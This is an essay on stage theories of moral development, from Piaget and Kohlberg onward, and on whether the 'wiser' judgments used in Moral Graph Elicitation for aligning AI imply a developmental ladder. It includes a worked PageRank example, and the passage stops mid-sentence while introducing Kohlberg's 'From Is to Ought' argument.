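# Stage theories of moral maturity and the judgment that one value is wiser than another

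## What a theory of moral stages claims

Stage theories of moral development hold that people's thinking about right and wrong passes through a series of distinct forms as they grow up. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed an early version in 1932, and the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began work on the best-known one in the 1950s. Teachers have planned lessons around these theories. Critics have attacked them for decades, often arguing that the series puts one sex, one culture or one political outlook at the top. The dispute now also bears on AI, because some researchers who want to guide AI systems by human values ask members of the public which of two values is "wiser".

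A mother might for years want obedience from her daughter above all, then, around the girl's twelfth birthday, start to care more about whether she can judge things for herself, even when the two of them disagree. The mother would probably call this growth. Her neighbour used to prize his son's judgment, but after a frightening year with him, he now wants the boy to do as he is told. He says that he has learned something too. Anyone who wants to call the mother's change growth and the neighbour's merely a change has to explain the difference, and can't do so by pointing out that her new view came later, because his did too.

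Stage theorists offer an account. It consists of five claims, which usually travel together:

1. Each stage is an organised whole. The mother's new outlook is a general way of reasoning, so it should also show in how she thinks about promises, school rules and the law.
2. The order is fixed. Nobody comes to prize judgment without having prized obedience first, and nobody goes back. (The neighbour is then either a counterexample or a man whose reasoning someone has misread.)
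3. Later stages integrate earlier ones. Under this claim, hierarchical integration, a later stage keeps what the earlier one could do and organises it within something wider. The mother still knows why a child must stop at the kerb when told.
4. The order is universal. Parents in Lagos and Osaka go through it too.
5. Later is better.

### From Piaget to Kohlberg

The list comes from Piaget, with one addition. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, gives Piaget's criteria for a true mental stage: stages differ in kind, form structured wholes, follow an invariant sequence, integrate earlier stages and appear in every culture. The first two can easily be combined into one claim. The addition is the claim that later stages are better.

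Snarey and Samuelson (2014) describe Piaget's view that organised cognitive structures govern what a child thinks and does, and that these structures change in an ordered sequence. Piaget told children about a boy who broke fifteen cups while trying to help his mother and another who broke one cup while trying to steal cookies. Younger children thought the first boy had done worse because he did more damage. Older children judged the boys by what they had meant to do. Piaget found several such shifts between the ages of ten and twelve. In one, children stopped treating rules as fixed by adults or by God and began treating them as arrangements that people may change by agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* describes the child as passing from a "heteronomous" phase of conformity to an "autonomous" one.

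Kohlberg suspected that moral thinking kept developing through adolescence. For his 1958 doctoral dissertation, he gave moral dilemmas to 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16 and classified the reasons they gave, regardless of which side they took. He proposed six stages, grouped into three levels: preconventional (reasons based on punishment and self-interest), conventional (reasons based on social expectations and law) and postconventional (reasons based on principles by which people can judge laws).

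Others revised Kohlberg's scheme or applied the idea of stages to other subjects. Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that Kohlberg's research reflected a male outlook, and described a morality of care that it had missed. James Rest built a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, as a simpler measure than Kohlberg's interview. Robert Kegan described growth, well into adult life, as becoming able to examine what had previously governed one's thinking unnoticed. William Perry studied how college students cope with theories that contradict each other. James Fowler proposed stages of religious faith, and Jane Loevinger proposed stages of ego development.

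### What the interviews can settle

Wholeness, fixed order, integration and universality are claims of fact, and evidence can count for or against each of them.

If a stage is a whole, a person should reason in much the same way about different problems. Kohlberg's subjects scored at their dominant stage about two-thirds of the time across nine dilemmas, which Crain considers a fair degree of consistency. Even the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose entry is largely friendly to Kohlberg, reports critics' objection that most subjects score at two adjacent stages, and some at three, out of a possible five. On these figures, a person's stage seems to describe only their most common way of reasoning.

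Fixed order is harder to test because it requires following the same children over many years. Interviews with children of different ages cannot show that any one child moved from stage to stage. In the first two studies that followed the same children, some teenagers seemed to skip a stage and others slipped back. Kohlberg responded by rewriting his scoring manual and, to some extent, his definitions of the stages. It is fair to be suspicious of this, but he and his colleagues developed the new manual on seven boys and then tested it on 51 others from the original sample, each of whom they had retested at least twice over twenty years. None of the 51 skipped a stage, and about 6 percent showed signs of going backwards.

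If later stages integrate earlier ones, people should still understand arguments from the stages they have left but think less of them. Rest gave adolescents arguments from different stages and found roughly this. They understood the lower arguments but disliked them. They preferred the highest argument they heard, whether or not they fully understood it. This is slightly awkward for the theory, because it is hard to prefer an argument for its breadth without understanding it.

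*Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development* reports that, in data from over 30 societies, moral development follows the same order but ends at different stages. Crain notes that researchers rarely found an adult beyond the third stage in isolated villages.

### Why "later is better" is a different kind of claim

Even if every one of these results had come out perfectly, psychologists would know only how moral thinking develops, not whether it ought to develop that way. Many changes happen in a fixed order worldwide without improving anything. For example, people everywhere lose the ability to focus on small print in middle age.

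Integration alone does not show that a later stage is better, though it seems a more promising argument because keeping an old insight and adding a new one sounds like a gain by definition. In Crain's account of Kohlberg, each stage recasts the insights of the one before in a broader framework, and in this sense is "more cognitively adequate". But a card cheat who goes on to run a fraudulent investment fund has also kept his earlier skills and organised them within something wider. The argument needs a further premise, that a moral judgment improves as it takes account of more of what matters, and some view of what does matter. I doubt many people would reject the premise outright, but interviews could not establish it.

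Kohlberg knew that he needed a standard from outside his data. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he turned to the philosophical literature and chose formal criteria in the tradition of Immanuel Kant to measure how far each stage had advanced. Although evidence cannot supply that standard, it can still defeat an argument for a stage's merit. For example, the argument that later stages are better because they integrate earlier ones would fail if people at later stages turned out to have lost what the earlier ones taught them.

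One can therefore accept some of the five claims without the others. According to the same encyclopedia entry, Kohlberg could have given up unified stages, integration, invariant sequence and universality and still had a theory of development, as the leading theorists of cognitive and social development do. A reader of the cross-cultural studies might accept the order of the stages but not the ranking. Someone else might accept only the ranking, thinking it better to respect a twelve-year-old's judgment than to demand her obedience but having no opinion about which view parents tend to reach first. That person does not have a developmental ladder, which is an ordered series of stages in which each later stage also counts as better.

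### Time and merit, persons and values

The order in which views develop is easy to confuse with their order of merit when most adults approve of the later view, as they do with Piaget's cups. *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* (Kohlberg, 1971) gives a less clear-cut example. At the age of four, Kohlberg's son refused to eat meat because he thought it was bad to kill animals. His parents argued with him about justified and unjustified killing, but he stayed a vegetarian for six months. Kohlberg tells the story to show that children do not simply take their values from their parents. It also illustrates the difference between the two orders, because people can agree on when the boy's view changed and still disagree about whether his later view was better.

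In the same essay, Kohlberg accuses relativists of confusing the fact that people have different moral values with the claim that they ought to. His warning applies equally to sequences, because the fact that people move from one value to another doesn't prove that they should.

Ranking persons also differs from ranking values. A stage score describes how someone reasons across many problems. The claim "When a girl is choosing her friends, respecting her judgment is wiser than demanding obedience" compares two values in one situation, without judging any particular parent. Kohlberg moves quickly from values to persons when he writes that basic values differ "largely because we are at different levels of maturity". On that view, a person's values show how mature they are. But a mother with the wiser view of friendships may have a foolish one about money. A high score doesn't make someone good,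 either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the standard criticisms that a person who reasons at the highest stage can still be a hypocrite and a cad.

If stages are wholes, so that a person reasons at the same stage in every context, then a single value shows that person's general level, and ranking values also ranks the people who hold them. Otherwise, holding the less wise value shows only that a person is missing something in that one context.

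### Where a ladder could hide in "wiser"

These distinctions matter for value elicitation, which means gathering people's values so that developers can use them to guide an AI system. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried one such procedure with 500 Americans. Participants considered how a chatbot should answer a difficult request, such as one from a parent who wants to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. A language model interviewed them and recorded what each cared about on a short values card. It also wrote transition stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. In one, the narrator believes in discipline, becomes absorbed in astronomy without needing discipline, and comes to value curiosity instead. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser, and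 the researchers used the answers to build a moral graph, a network showing which values people judged wiser in which contexts.

The definition of "wiser" may imply a developmental ladder, although nobody asks participants about stages. For Klingefjord and colleagues, a person considers one value wiser than another in a context if, having learned to choose by it, they no longer need to choose by the other there, for example because the new value clarified what was really important about the old one. "Having learned" puts the values in order in time, and "no longer need" suggests some integration of the old value into the new. The researchers also describe the graph as a map of moral learning, with transitions from lesser to wiser values, which treats later values as better. However, the definition includes no list of stages or universal sequence, and it applies to one context at a time.

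The stages could instead come from the habits of those who apply the word "wiser", however it is defined. A participant who reads about a parent giving up obedience as a value may say the parent became wiser because she sees that the new value clarified the old one. She may also say so because people where she comes from regard that change as part of growing up. The researchers record the same answer in both cases. Their wording allows for the second reason because the definition compares two values, while the question asks whether a person became wiser. They acknowledge that their stories do not guarantee that participants use "wiser" as intended. The language model that writes the stories also has habits, which it picked up in training.

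The two possibilities call for different evidence. A careful reader can work out from the definition's wording what it commits its users to. Habits would show only across many comparisons, if values typical of a supposedly later stage were repeatedly judged wiser than values typical of an earlier one in contexts that had little else in common. Even that pattern could arise because the values judged wiser really were better.

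## Calling a value wiser without a theory of stages

The neighbour who went back to wanting obedience is awkward for a stage theorist. We can avoid the problem by calling a new value wiser than the old one if it corrects a mistake in it. The neighbour may have overlooked how much danger his son was in, and the mother may have overlooked how soon her daughter would have to manage without her. If so, both parents learned something, although they moved in opposite directions, and we can judge this without a sequence of stages.

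Klingefjord and colleagues build their notion of wisdom on this idea. They took half of it from Charles Taylor and half from Ruth Chang, both philosophers.

### Taylor's argument from transitions

Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), thinks most people expect too much of an argument that one moral view is better than another. They want a consideration that both sides must accept and that is also strong enough to settle the dispute. In a deep dispute such as the one over abortion, one side rejects any consideration strong enough to settle it. Many people conclude that moral views come down to what feels right to each of us.

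Taylor blames a model of argument in which we assess each view separately and then compare the results. He suggests that we instead look at the move from one view to the other and ask whether it was a gain. He describes three ways of showing that it was.

The first comes from the history of science, and Taylor borrows it from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they could not explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. Galileo's theory dropped the assumption that continued motion needs a cause. It explained both the cannonball's flight and why the Aristotelians had struggled to account for it. The Aristotelians could not give a similar account of Galileo's theory.

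In the second, the winning side appeals to something the losing side had always recognised but had treated as minor. Taylor's moral example is the public torture of criminals in the eighteenth century. He doubts that the spectators thought pain was irrelevant. They thought a terrible crime had upset the order of the universe and a terrible punishment put it right. When belief in that order declined, there was much less to outweigh the ordinary reason against hurting people. Taylor allows that there were other causes too.

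The third way needs no shared consideration. Someone removes a contradiction, clears up a confusion, or notices something relevant that they had been ignoring. Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can do both. Then he sees that people can, and he has good reason to trust his new view because he knows how he reached it. Pete, an eldest child, screams at his parents and is arrogant with his younger siblings. He had half-believed that the eldest is owed more, a principle he would never have defended out loud, and he gives it up once he recognises this. Taylor argues that we can tell Pete's new view is better because we can see that the change removed a mistake. Normally we would reason in the other direction and call the change progress because the new view is better.

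Klingefjord and colleagues use Taylor's term "epistemic gain" for a change of this kind. The encyclopedia entry *Taylor, Charles (1931–)* (Calhoun and Abbey, 2018) presents the term as his alternative to dividing views into the true and the false. Calling Pete's change an epistemic gain means only that he does better to hold his new view than his old one, whatever finally turns out to be true. A still better view may come along later. Someone who starts from a third view, such as that the youngest is owed most, learns nothing from Pete's case about whether to change views.

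According to Taylor, Pete's parents first described him to a social worker as feeling cheated of his rights, and Pete later accepted the description. The worry is that a boy whose family had simply worn him down might also accept it, and might also feel calmer afterwards. Taylor's general answer is that the story of a real gain can be told convincingly in only one direction. But Pete's story can be reversed, so that a modest boy realises he has been suppressing a fair claim to be treated as the eldest. Some families would find that version quite convincing. The test is useful, but its result depends partly on who hears the story.

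Taylor himself sees limits to such arguments, saying that relativism "still has something going for it" where people from very different cultures disagree, though he thinks we should try argument before giving up. He also has views about the direction in which people ought to move. The epistemic gain he describes in this essay is coming to see one's own society as one among many possible ones. This is close to Kohlberg's step from conventional to postconventional thinking, in which people become able to judge the rules they grew up with. Taylor also suggests that history can plausibly be read as a repeated movement towards greater respect for individual human beings. But his form of argument does not depend on these views, because Joe would still have cleared up a confusion about Anne even if Taylor were wrong about the whole of history.

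### Chang's more comprehensive value

In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) describes a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. One is original but has little feeling for the history of the subject. The other is less original but has slightly more feeling for history. The committee says that the first is better "all things considered", and this seems right. Chang asks how the committee decided how much originality counts against historical sensitivity.

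Chang answers that the committee has in mind what she calls a more comprehensive value, philosophical talent. It includes both originality and historical sensitivity and determines how much each matters. She thinks we rely on such values even when we have no name for them. In 1950, two secretaries could have agreed that demanding sexual favours from an employee was worse than treating predatory behaviour as a joke. They had no term for what the two acts had in common, which we now call sexual harassment.

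Chang argues that people can't simply invent a wider value whenever it suits them. In Chang's thought experiment, someone has to choose the best of three things: a corkscrew judged by its usefulness, an equation judged by its beauty, and a plate of sea urchin sushi judged by its taste. Nobody would know where to begin. We could announce that beauty counts ten times as much as taste, but we would be making the weights up. With a genuine wider value, a person can get the weights wrong, as someone would if they thought neat handwriting was the main part of philosophical talent.

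Chang admits that she cannot explain what holds a comprehensive value together. She compares it to the picture that shows how the pieces of a jigsaw fit, and calls the rest a mystery. James Okapal's *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* criticises her defence of the theory. Klingefjord and colleagues, however, do not need most of the theory. Chang claims that a wider value lies behind nearly every judgment in which we weigh unlike considerations, while they need only claim that people sometimes find a value by which they can decide, for example, when to be honest and when to be tactful.

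A more comprehensive value resembles a higher stage in hierarchical integration, since it keeps the narrower values and organises them. But Chang is comparing options, such as two candidates for a job. She does not claim that people acquire the narrower values first, and on her account someone could have the wider value from the start. She also does not arrange all values under a single highest one. In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, she says that each conflict between morality and self-interest that we can resolve has some wider value behind it, which need not be the same in every case.

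### The definition of "wiser"

Klingefjord and colleagues combine the two ideas in their definition of "wiser" (definition 2.3). The core requirement is that someone who has learned to choose by the wiser value, A, no longer needs to choose by the other, B, in that context. There must also be a reason she no longer needs B, and the definition gives two examples. A may have clarified what was really important about B, which draws on Taylor, or A may have balanced B adequately with other important values, which draws on Chang.

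The requirement of a reason excludes cases in which a person has merely replaced one value with another. A hospital manager who learns to choose by speed may stop choosing by courtesy, but only because she has stopped noticing patients' feelings. Speed has neither clarified courtesy nor balanced it with anything. Klingefjord and colleagues would call this a "shift in focus", meaning that she has decided something else matters.

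The definition is also relative to a person. It defines what it is for someone to *consider* a value wiser, and leaves open whether she is right. That makes it easier to apply than Taylor's notion, under which Pete could be wrong to think he had gained anything. But two people can both meet the definition while ranking the same two values in opposite orders, as the mother and the neighbour might. Someone still has to combine their answers before they can guide an AI system.

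### From an interview to a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues call their procedure Moral Graph Elicitation. It has six steps before any ranking.

1. **Interview.** A participant chooses one of the difficult questions and says what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. A second chatbot, built on OpenAI's model GPT-4, then asks about the participant's own life. It might ask about a time when she lived by the value, or about someone she admires for it. One woman began by saying that abortion is murder. Asked about her own experience, she recalled thinking that she was pregnant in college, when she would have had an abortion, and said that she had since "matured in my faith".
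2. **Values card.** The chatbot writes down what the participant pays attention to when she makes such a choice. It is supposed to leave out anything that is merely a means to an end. When you choose a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, you check that it is open, and you may also look for somewhere quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second belongs on a card. The participant can correct the card before she accepts it.
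3. **Merging duplicates.** Software looks for earlier cards with similar wording, and a language model judges whether any of them expresses the same value. If one does, the participant sees the earlier card and says how well it represents her.
4. **Transition story.** GPT-4 picks out pairs of values in which one might be a wiser version of the other. It states what both are really about and what the second clarifies about the first, then writes the story.
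5. **Vote.** Each participant votes on three stories close to her own concerns. She can answer yes (the person became wiser), no or not sure.
6. **Edge.** If a majority agrees that one value is wiser in that context, the researchers draw an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one.

The fifth step departs from the definition, which says that a person considers A wiser once she has *learned to choose by it*. A participant who has only read a short story about A is predicting what she would think if she had learned to choose by it, or judging the reasons given in the story. Klingefjord and colleagues are aware of this and count it in the method's favour that people can assess moral reasoning "without having lived through it themselves". Perhaps people can, but Taylor's Joe had reason to trust his new view because he had made the change himself, while a reader of Joe's story has to trust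 the story's account.

### How PageRank turns votes into a ranking

Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning value in each context using PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that Lawrence Page and colleagues published in 1999. PageRank treats a page as important if important pages link to it. In a moral graph, arrows take the place of links.

In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot whether her novel is any good. Participants propose three values to guide the answer: tact, honesty and respect. Of the 40 people who compare tact with honesty, 30 say that honesty is wiser. Of the 10 who compare honesty with respect, 6 say that respect is wiser, because it shows when to be blunt and when to be gentle. Nobody compares tact with respect, so the graph has only two arrows, from tact to honesty and from honesty to respect.

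On a simple count of votes, honesty wins by 30 to 6. PageRank gives a different result. It scores each value by the share of time that an imaginary reader moving among the three values would spend there in the long run. At each step, she has an 85 percent chance of following an arrow and otherwise jumps to one of the three values at random. From respect, which has no arrow leading out, she always jumps at random. Klingefjord and colleagues do not give their formula or say what percentage they used; 85 is the usual choice.

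Writing T, H and R for the scores of tact, honesty and respect:

T = 0.05 + 0.85 × R/3

H = 0.05 + 0.85 × (T + R/3)

R = 0.05 + 0.85 × (H + R/3)

The 0.05 is each value's third of the remaining 15 percent. The R/3 appears because respect has no outgoing arrow, so we split its score equally among all three values. If each value starts with a third of the total and we apply the equations repeatedly, the scores soon settle.

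| | Tact | Honesty | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one round | 0.144 | 0.428 | 0.428 |
| After two rounds | 0.171 | 0.294 | 0.535 |
| Settled | 0.184 | 0.341 | 0.474 |

Respect wins with 6 votes because the support that honesty won against tact passes to it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to recruitment. You ask each person to refer you to the best person they know and then follow the referrals, instead of asking everyone in the world to vote for a candidate. This lets a better idea held by a few people prevail over a more popular one. In the trial, many women who had considered an abortion put forward a value that rose to the top this way.

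One drawback is that the method can ignore the size of a majority. Tact has only one outgoing arrow, so it passes the same score to honesty whether 30 people out of 40 agreed or 21 did. The six people who preferred respect to honesty effectively decided the result. The method also assumes that if honesty is wiser than tact and respect is wiser than honesty, then respect is wiser than tact. Klingefjord and colleagues say that this seems to hold over one step but needs more research.

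### What the trial measured

The 500 participants matched the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. Their agreement is evidence about Americans, and the researchers do not claim to know how the method would work in Nigeria or China. Participants could choose among three questions: a Christian girl's question about abortion, a parent's question about homework, and a question about the weapons that rioters carried on January 6th. The researchers deliberately picked divisive questions, which makes the agreement more impressive than agreement on uncontroversial ones would have been, but three questions are a small sample of what people ask a chatbot.

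The researchers also tested whether the values were useful beyond the question that had produced them. They showed participants cards from all three questions and asked which were wise for the question they had chosen. Participants picked cards written for their own question 38.2 percent of the time and cards written for the others 38.3 percent. The researchers conclude that the values generalise. They may be right, but the software had already selected the cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, and the cards may also have been general enough to suit almost anything.

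The median participant finished in 15 minutes, which is quick enough to make a large study practical. But it is a short time to be interviewed about one's deepest concerns and then judge other people's, and it leaves no time to try living by a new value.

After merging, the graph contained 85 values and 100 edges. There are 3,570 ways to pair 85 values, so people's votes produced an edge for at most about 3 percent of the pairs. People voted only on pairs that GPT-4 had proposed as plausible, so a missing edge usually means that nobody voted on the pair, not that people judged the two values equally wise.

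The graph had one small cycle. A cycle would occur in the example above if people also judged tact wiser than respect, so that the arrows formed a circle. All three values would then score one third, and there would be no winner. The researchers ignored the edges of the cycle. Finding only one suggests that participants were not voting at random, although cycles have little chance to form when a graph has so few edges, spread over several contexts. The researchers also left out conflicts they could not resolve, which they say happened about 4 percent of the time. Both omissions make the finished graph somewhat more consistent than people's opinions were.

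At the end, participants saw their own value beside two neighbours from the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. When asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position, 89 percent said yes. This is good evidence that people did not feel cheated by the process, but weak evidence about the graph as a whole, because each person saw only three values from it.

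In an appendix, however, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the same figure differently, saying that 89 percent of the people whose value ranked as less wise endorse the wiser value ahead of their own. This is a much stronger claim, because people can accept a result as fair without thinking that the winning value is wiser than theirs. The researchers build on the stronger claim. They hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add new values to a moral graph and that humans could check its work, and as evidence they cite the participants who endorsed values that others had judged wiser than theirs. If the participants endorsed only the fairness of the result, this evidence for that hope is weaker.

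### Whether the ranking is a ladder

A moral graph lacks most features of a developmental ladder. Like the definition behind it, it has no stages and covers one context at a time. People do not have to pass through the values in order, so a participant can start with respect and never have cared much for tact. The top value is also provisional, since a later group might judge some fourth value wiser than respect in the example.

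The graph also leaves many values unranked. In the trial, participants compared a parenting value about igniting a child's curiosity with one about a healthy family life, and found neither wiser than the other. A stage theory would have to place both at the same stage or one at a later stage.

PageRank hides some of this because it gives every value a score, including values that nobody compared. If a participant in the example had also proposed humour, and nobody had judged it against another value, it would have tied with tact for last place. Readers might then think that people had found humour unwise, when nobody had been asked. The arrows show only the judgments people made, so they are a better place than the ranking to start looking for a ladder.

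Training would remove still more of the openness. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest retrieving the highest-ranking value for each context and rewarding a model's answers for following it. Although that value may be provisional in theory, it would remain the highest for people who use that model until someone trains another.

The reason for drawing a graph at all offers a better argument for finding a theory of stages here, but it doesn't require one. Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging or voting on values partly because people's values "change productively over time" as they learn. An average, they say, would give "the fat middle of wisdom" and miss its "forward edge". This sounds much like the claim that later values are better, but their case needs only the weaker premise that *some* changes correct mistakes and that participants can tell which ones do. Whether participants can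 tell is open to doubt, but that doubt is about people's judgment, not about stages.

### What the later work changes

All three researchers also contributed to a much broader proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment*, in which Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies and markets, should align with what people value. They want ways of recording values that include reasons and social meaning, which they call "thick models of value". Moral Graph Elicitation is one of their main examples, though they concede that the overall approach is still mostly theoretical.

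Edelman and colleagues keep both routes to wisdom. One value can improve on another by addressing an error or omission in it. And when two values such as honesty and tact conflict, a more comprehensive one such as respect can explain when each should come first. But they now speak mostly of "improvement" instead of wisdom, and they specify that a change has to be an improvement from the point of view of the person who holds the value, or of a moral community. They also extend the idea to norms. A better norm might be one that helps a group reach better outcomes reliably, and shared standards need reasons that can justify them to others.

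The later paper gives more weight than the earlier one to changes for the worse. It aims to distinguish a person who has reconsidered what matters from one whose values have drifted under pressure or manipulation, and its test is whether she would endorse the change after further reflection. It also argues that a record of bare preferences would make a society's rejection of slavery look like an arbitrary change of taste, and it instead treats that rejection as a "direction of travel" with general moral principles behind it. The paper therefore accepts that there is moral progress, but the principles are meant to identify its direction without a sequence of psychological stages.

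None of this seems to come from developmental psychology. The 2024 paper's reference list does not include Piaget, Kohlberg, Gilligan, Kegan or Loevinger. The paper mentions moral psychology mainly to criticize most of it for describing values too vaguely, as broad motives such as purity. The 2025 paper says that "philosophical models of moral learning" can ground its distinction between good and bad changes. This is decent evidence of what the researchers meant by "wiser", but not of what participants meant, since they had not read Taylor or Chang.

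The new wording also exposes a problem that the definition had left for voting to settle. The mother and the neighbour have both improved from their own points of view. If they disagree about what a chatbot should tell a third parent, asking them to reflect further may only make both more certain. The community then has to decide, and the parent whose value loses is entitled to ask for the community's reasons.

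## Kohlberg: later stages give better moral reasons

A parent who asks for reasons also needs a way to tell good reasons from poor ones, and Kohlberg thought he could provide one. He claimed that people give better reasons for their moral judgments as they develop. Much of his evidence came from boys' answers to questions about a theft.

### The Heinz dilemma

In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town discovered a form of radium that might save her. He pays $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, tries to borrow from everyone he knows but raises only about $1,000. He asks the druggist to lower the price or let him pay later. The druggist refuses, because he discovered the drug and intends to make money from it. Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Should he have done that?

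Kohlberg cared little whether a boy said yes or no. He wanted to know why, and he sorted the reasons into six stages, which Crain illustrates with typical answers:

1. Obedience and punishment. Right is whatever powerful people allow. Stealing is bad, children say, "because you'll get punished".
2. Individual interests and fair deals. People want different things, and each may pursue his own. In one boy's view, Heinz could take the drug to keep his wife alive, or leave it alone if he would rather have a younger and prettier one.
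3. Good relationships. What matters is having kind motives and caring for the people close to you. Don, aged 13, said that Heinz loved his wife, that anyone would have done the same, and that the druggist was to blame for overcharging.
4. Social order. One person said that if everybody set up his own beliefs about right and wrong, there would be chaos.
5. Social contract and individual rights. People ask which rights any good society would protect and how its members could change its laws fairly. A young man said that life is more important than property, and that Heinz should save even a stranger. He thought the judge should still punish Heinz, but lightly.
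6. Universal principles. People look for a decision that everyone involved could accept from everyone else's position. On Kohlberg's account, even the druggist would give up the drug if he had to decide without knowing whether he was the druggist or the dying woman.

Stages 1 and 2 form the preconventional level, 3 and 4 the conventional level, and 5 and 6 the postconventional level.

A person's stage depends on the reasons they give, not on whether they think Heinz should steal. Most children at Stage 1 think Heinz did wrong, but a Stage 1 child can also defend him by saying that he asked first and took nothing big, so he won't get punished. A boy at Stage 2 argued both ways, saying that Heinz might need his wife to look after the children but might also get more years in prison than he could stand. A small child and a judge might both say that stealing is against the law. If asked to explain,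 the child can only add that thieves go to jail, while the judge can describe what laws do for people who have never met.

A person's vocabulary does not determine their stage either. People at Stages 4 and 5 both talk about a right to life. Someone at Stage 4 may believe in it because the Bible teaches it, and Crain presumes that this person would put property first if their group did. Someone at Stage 5 has tried to work out what any society ought to value, and may argue that property means little without life.

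At Stage 6, however, the reason is hard to separate from the choice. Kohlberg thought that everyone who reasoned impartially about Heinz would agree that the wife must have the drug. On this view, someone who took great care to be impartial and still sided with the druggist would have made a mistake. The highest stage therefore includes an opinion about what is right as well as a way of thinking about it.

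### How an interview becomes a score

In the Moral Judgment Interview, the interviewer presents a series of dilemmas and follows each with questions. After the Heinz story, the interviewer asks whether Heinz had a right to steal the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give him. These questions help identify the stage of a person's reasoning, because an answer such as "it's against the law" fits more than one stage.

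Scorers then classify the reasons. Kohlberg found that independent judges agreed closely when they scored a sample of the interviews. This is good evidence that different people can apply the categories in the same way, but it has no bearing on whether he put them in the right order.

Kohlberg later decided that his early methods had confused the structure of people's reasoning with its content, the things they cared about. He spent the last decade of his life on a scoring system that would separate the two. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, describe its four layers. At each layer, the scorer holds some aspect of the content constant before making the next distinction, and the fourth contains only very abstract descriptions of the stages. Suppose someone says that Heinz must obey the law because there would otherwise be chaos. This sounds like Stage 4,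 but the scorer has to set aside the norm the speaker accepts (obeying the law) and the thing he values (order), and look for the structure of the argument.

Rest and colleagues doubt that a more abstract score is a better one. They would rather know whether scoring produces the range of stages Kohlberg expected and whether the scores help explain anything else. Without those checks, researchers could keep adjusting the scoring manual until development looked orderly and learn little about how people think.

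### What twenty years of interviews showed

Kohlberg's core sample was boys from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago. Crain counts 72 boys, while *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas* (Snarey and Samuelson, 2014) gives 84. The sample included no girls, which later became an objection to the theory. Kohlberg followed the boys for two decades, and *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1983) reports the results.

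None of the boys retested with the revised manual skipped a stage, which is impressive. Years could pass between interviews, and a boy who went through Stage 3 quickly in that time would have seemed to jump from Stage 2 to Stage 4. Either moral reasoning changes slowly, or the manual tends to place the same person in neighbouring stages. The few reversals weaken Kohlberg's case less than they might seem to, since any imperfect measure would produce a few.

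The highest stages are harder to defend. Scorers rarely found postconventional thinking in the United States or anywhere else, which Rest and colleagues count among the most serious problems with Kohlberg's research. They consider it especially serious because Kohlberg defined the whole sequence from the perspective of Stages 5 and 6. If hardly anyone reaches these stages, interviews provide little evidence that moral development leads to them.

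Stage 6 fared worst. In theory, it differs from Stage 5 over civil disobedience. People at Stage 5 hesitate to break a law that their fellow citizens could change democratically, unless it clearly violates someone's rights. People at Stage 6 believe their commitment to justice obliges them to disobey unjust laws. Martin Luther King argued for this obligation, and accepted the penalties for disobedience because he also respected the general need for law.

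Kohlberg and other researchers could not find people who consistently reasoned at Stage 6, and he also concluded that his dilemmas could not distinguish Stage 6 from Stage 5. He removed Stage 6 from the scoring manual, called it a "theoretical stage" and scored all postconventional answers as Stage 5. Crain describes this as a temporary measure. Kohlberg, Levine and Hewer (1983) discuss the change in *Moral Stages* under the heading "The attenuation of stage 6". Kohlberg still treated Stage 6 as the ideal endpoint of development, so his explanation of why later stages are better depended on a stage at which he no longer scored anyone.

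### What each stage repairs

In his more modest argument for the ranking, Kohlberg argued that each stage deals with a problem that people at the previous stage could not solve. This argument does not depend on Stage 6.

Caring about motives and feelings works well among family and friends, whom we can get to know. But Don's answer doesn't help us decide how strangers should treat each other, which people at Stage 4 settle with laws and duties. A totalitarian society can also keep excellent order, so at Stage 5 people ask which laws a good society would have. Even a fair vote can produce a law that harms a minority, and at Stage 6 people look for principles for judging such results.

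Crain imagines a conversation about some recent legislation. A young man thinks that even people who object to it must comply, since society depends on its laws. A young woman replies that some well-organised societies, such as Nazi Germany, were not particularly moral. He can't answer her by talking about order, so he starts to think about what else a law needs. Kohlberg thought people develop through the stages largely by having arguments like this, not by being taught the stages directly or by following a genetic plan.

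The young man's change of mind looks much like one of Taylor's transitions. He has noticed something relevant he had been leaving out, and we can call this a gain without knowing that Kohlberg places the two views at stages 4 and 5.

But the argument has to succeed separately at each step. The woman has shown that order is not enough, but not what to add to it. Experience can also teach the opposite lesson. Someone who has always asked whether laws are just might live through a civil war and discover how much depends on people obeying them anyway. Kohlberg could say that this person has kept her principles and learned to apply them better. Perhaps she has, but a man who moves from principles to order could equally say that he has kept his principles and learned how much weight to give them.

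### The argument from the form of a moral judgment

Kohlberg wanted a stronger conclusion than this. As a young man, he served on a freighter that carried refugees from Europe to Israel. Lapsley writes that Kohlberg saw his theory as a response to the Nazi ethos and to social scientists who had no means of opposing it. If morality is only what a society teaches its members, a Nazi officer can say that he followed his society's morality, but Kohlberg wanted to be able to say that the officer's reasons were worse.

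He made the case in "From Is to Ought" (1971). In the subtitle, he offers to explain how to commit the naturalistic fallacy "and get away with it". The fallacy, roughly, is to treat facts as if they settled what people ought to do. Crysdale (1987), in *From "Is" to "Ought"*, reconstructs his argument, which has four main steps:

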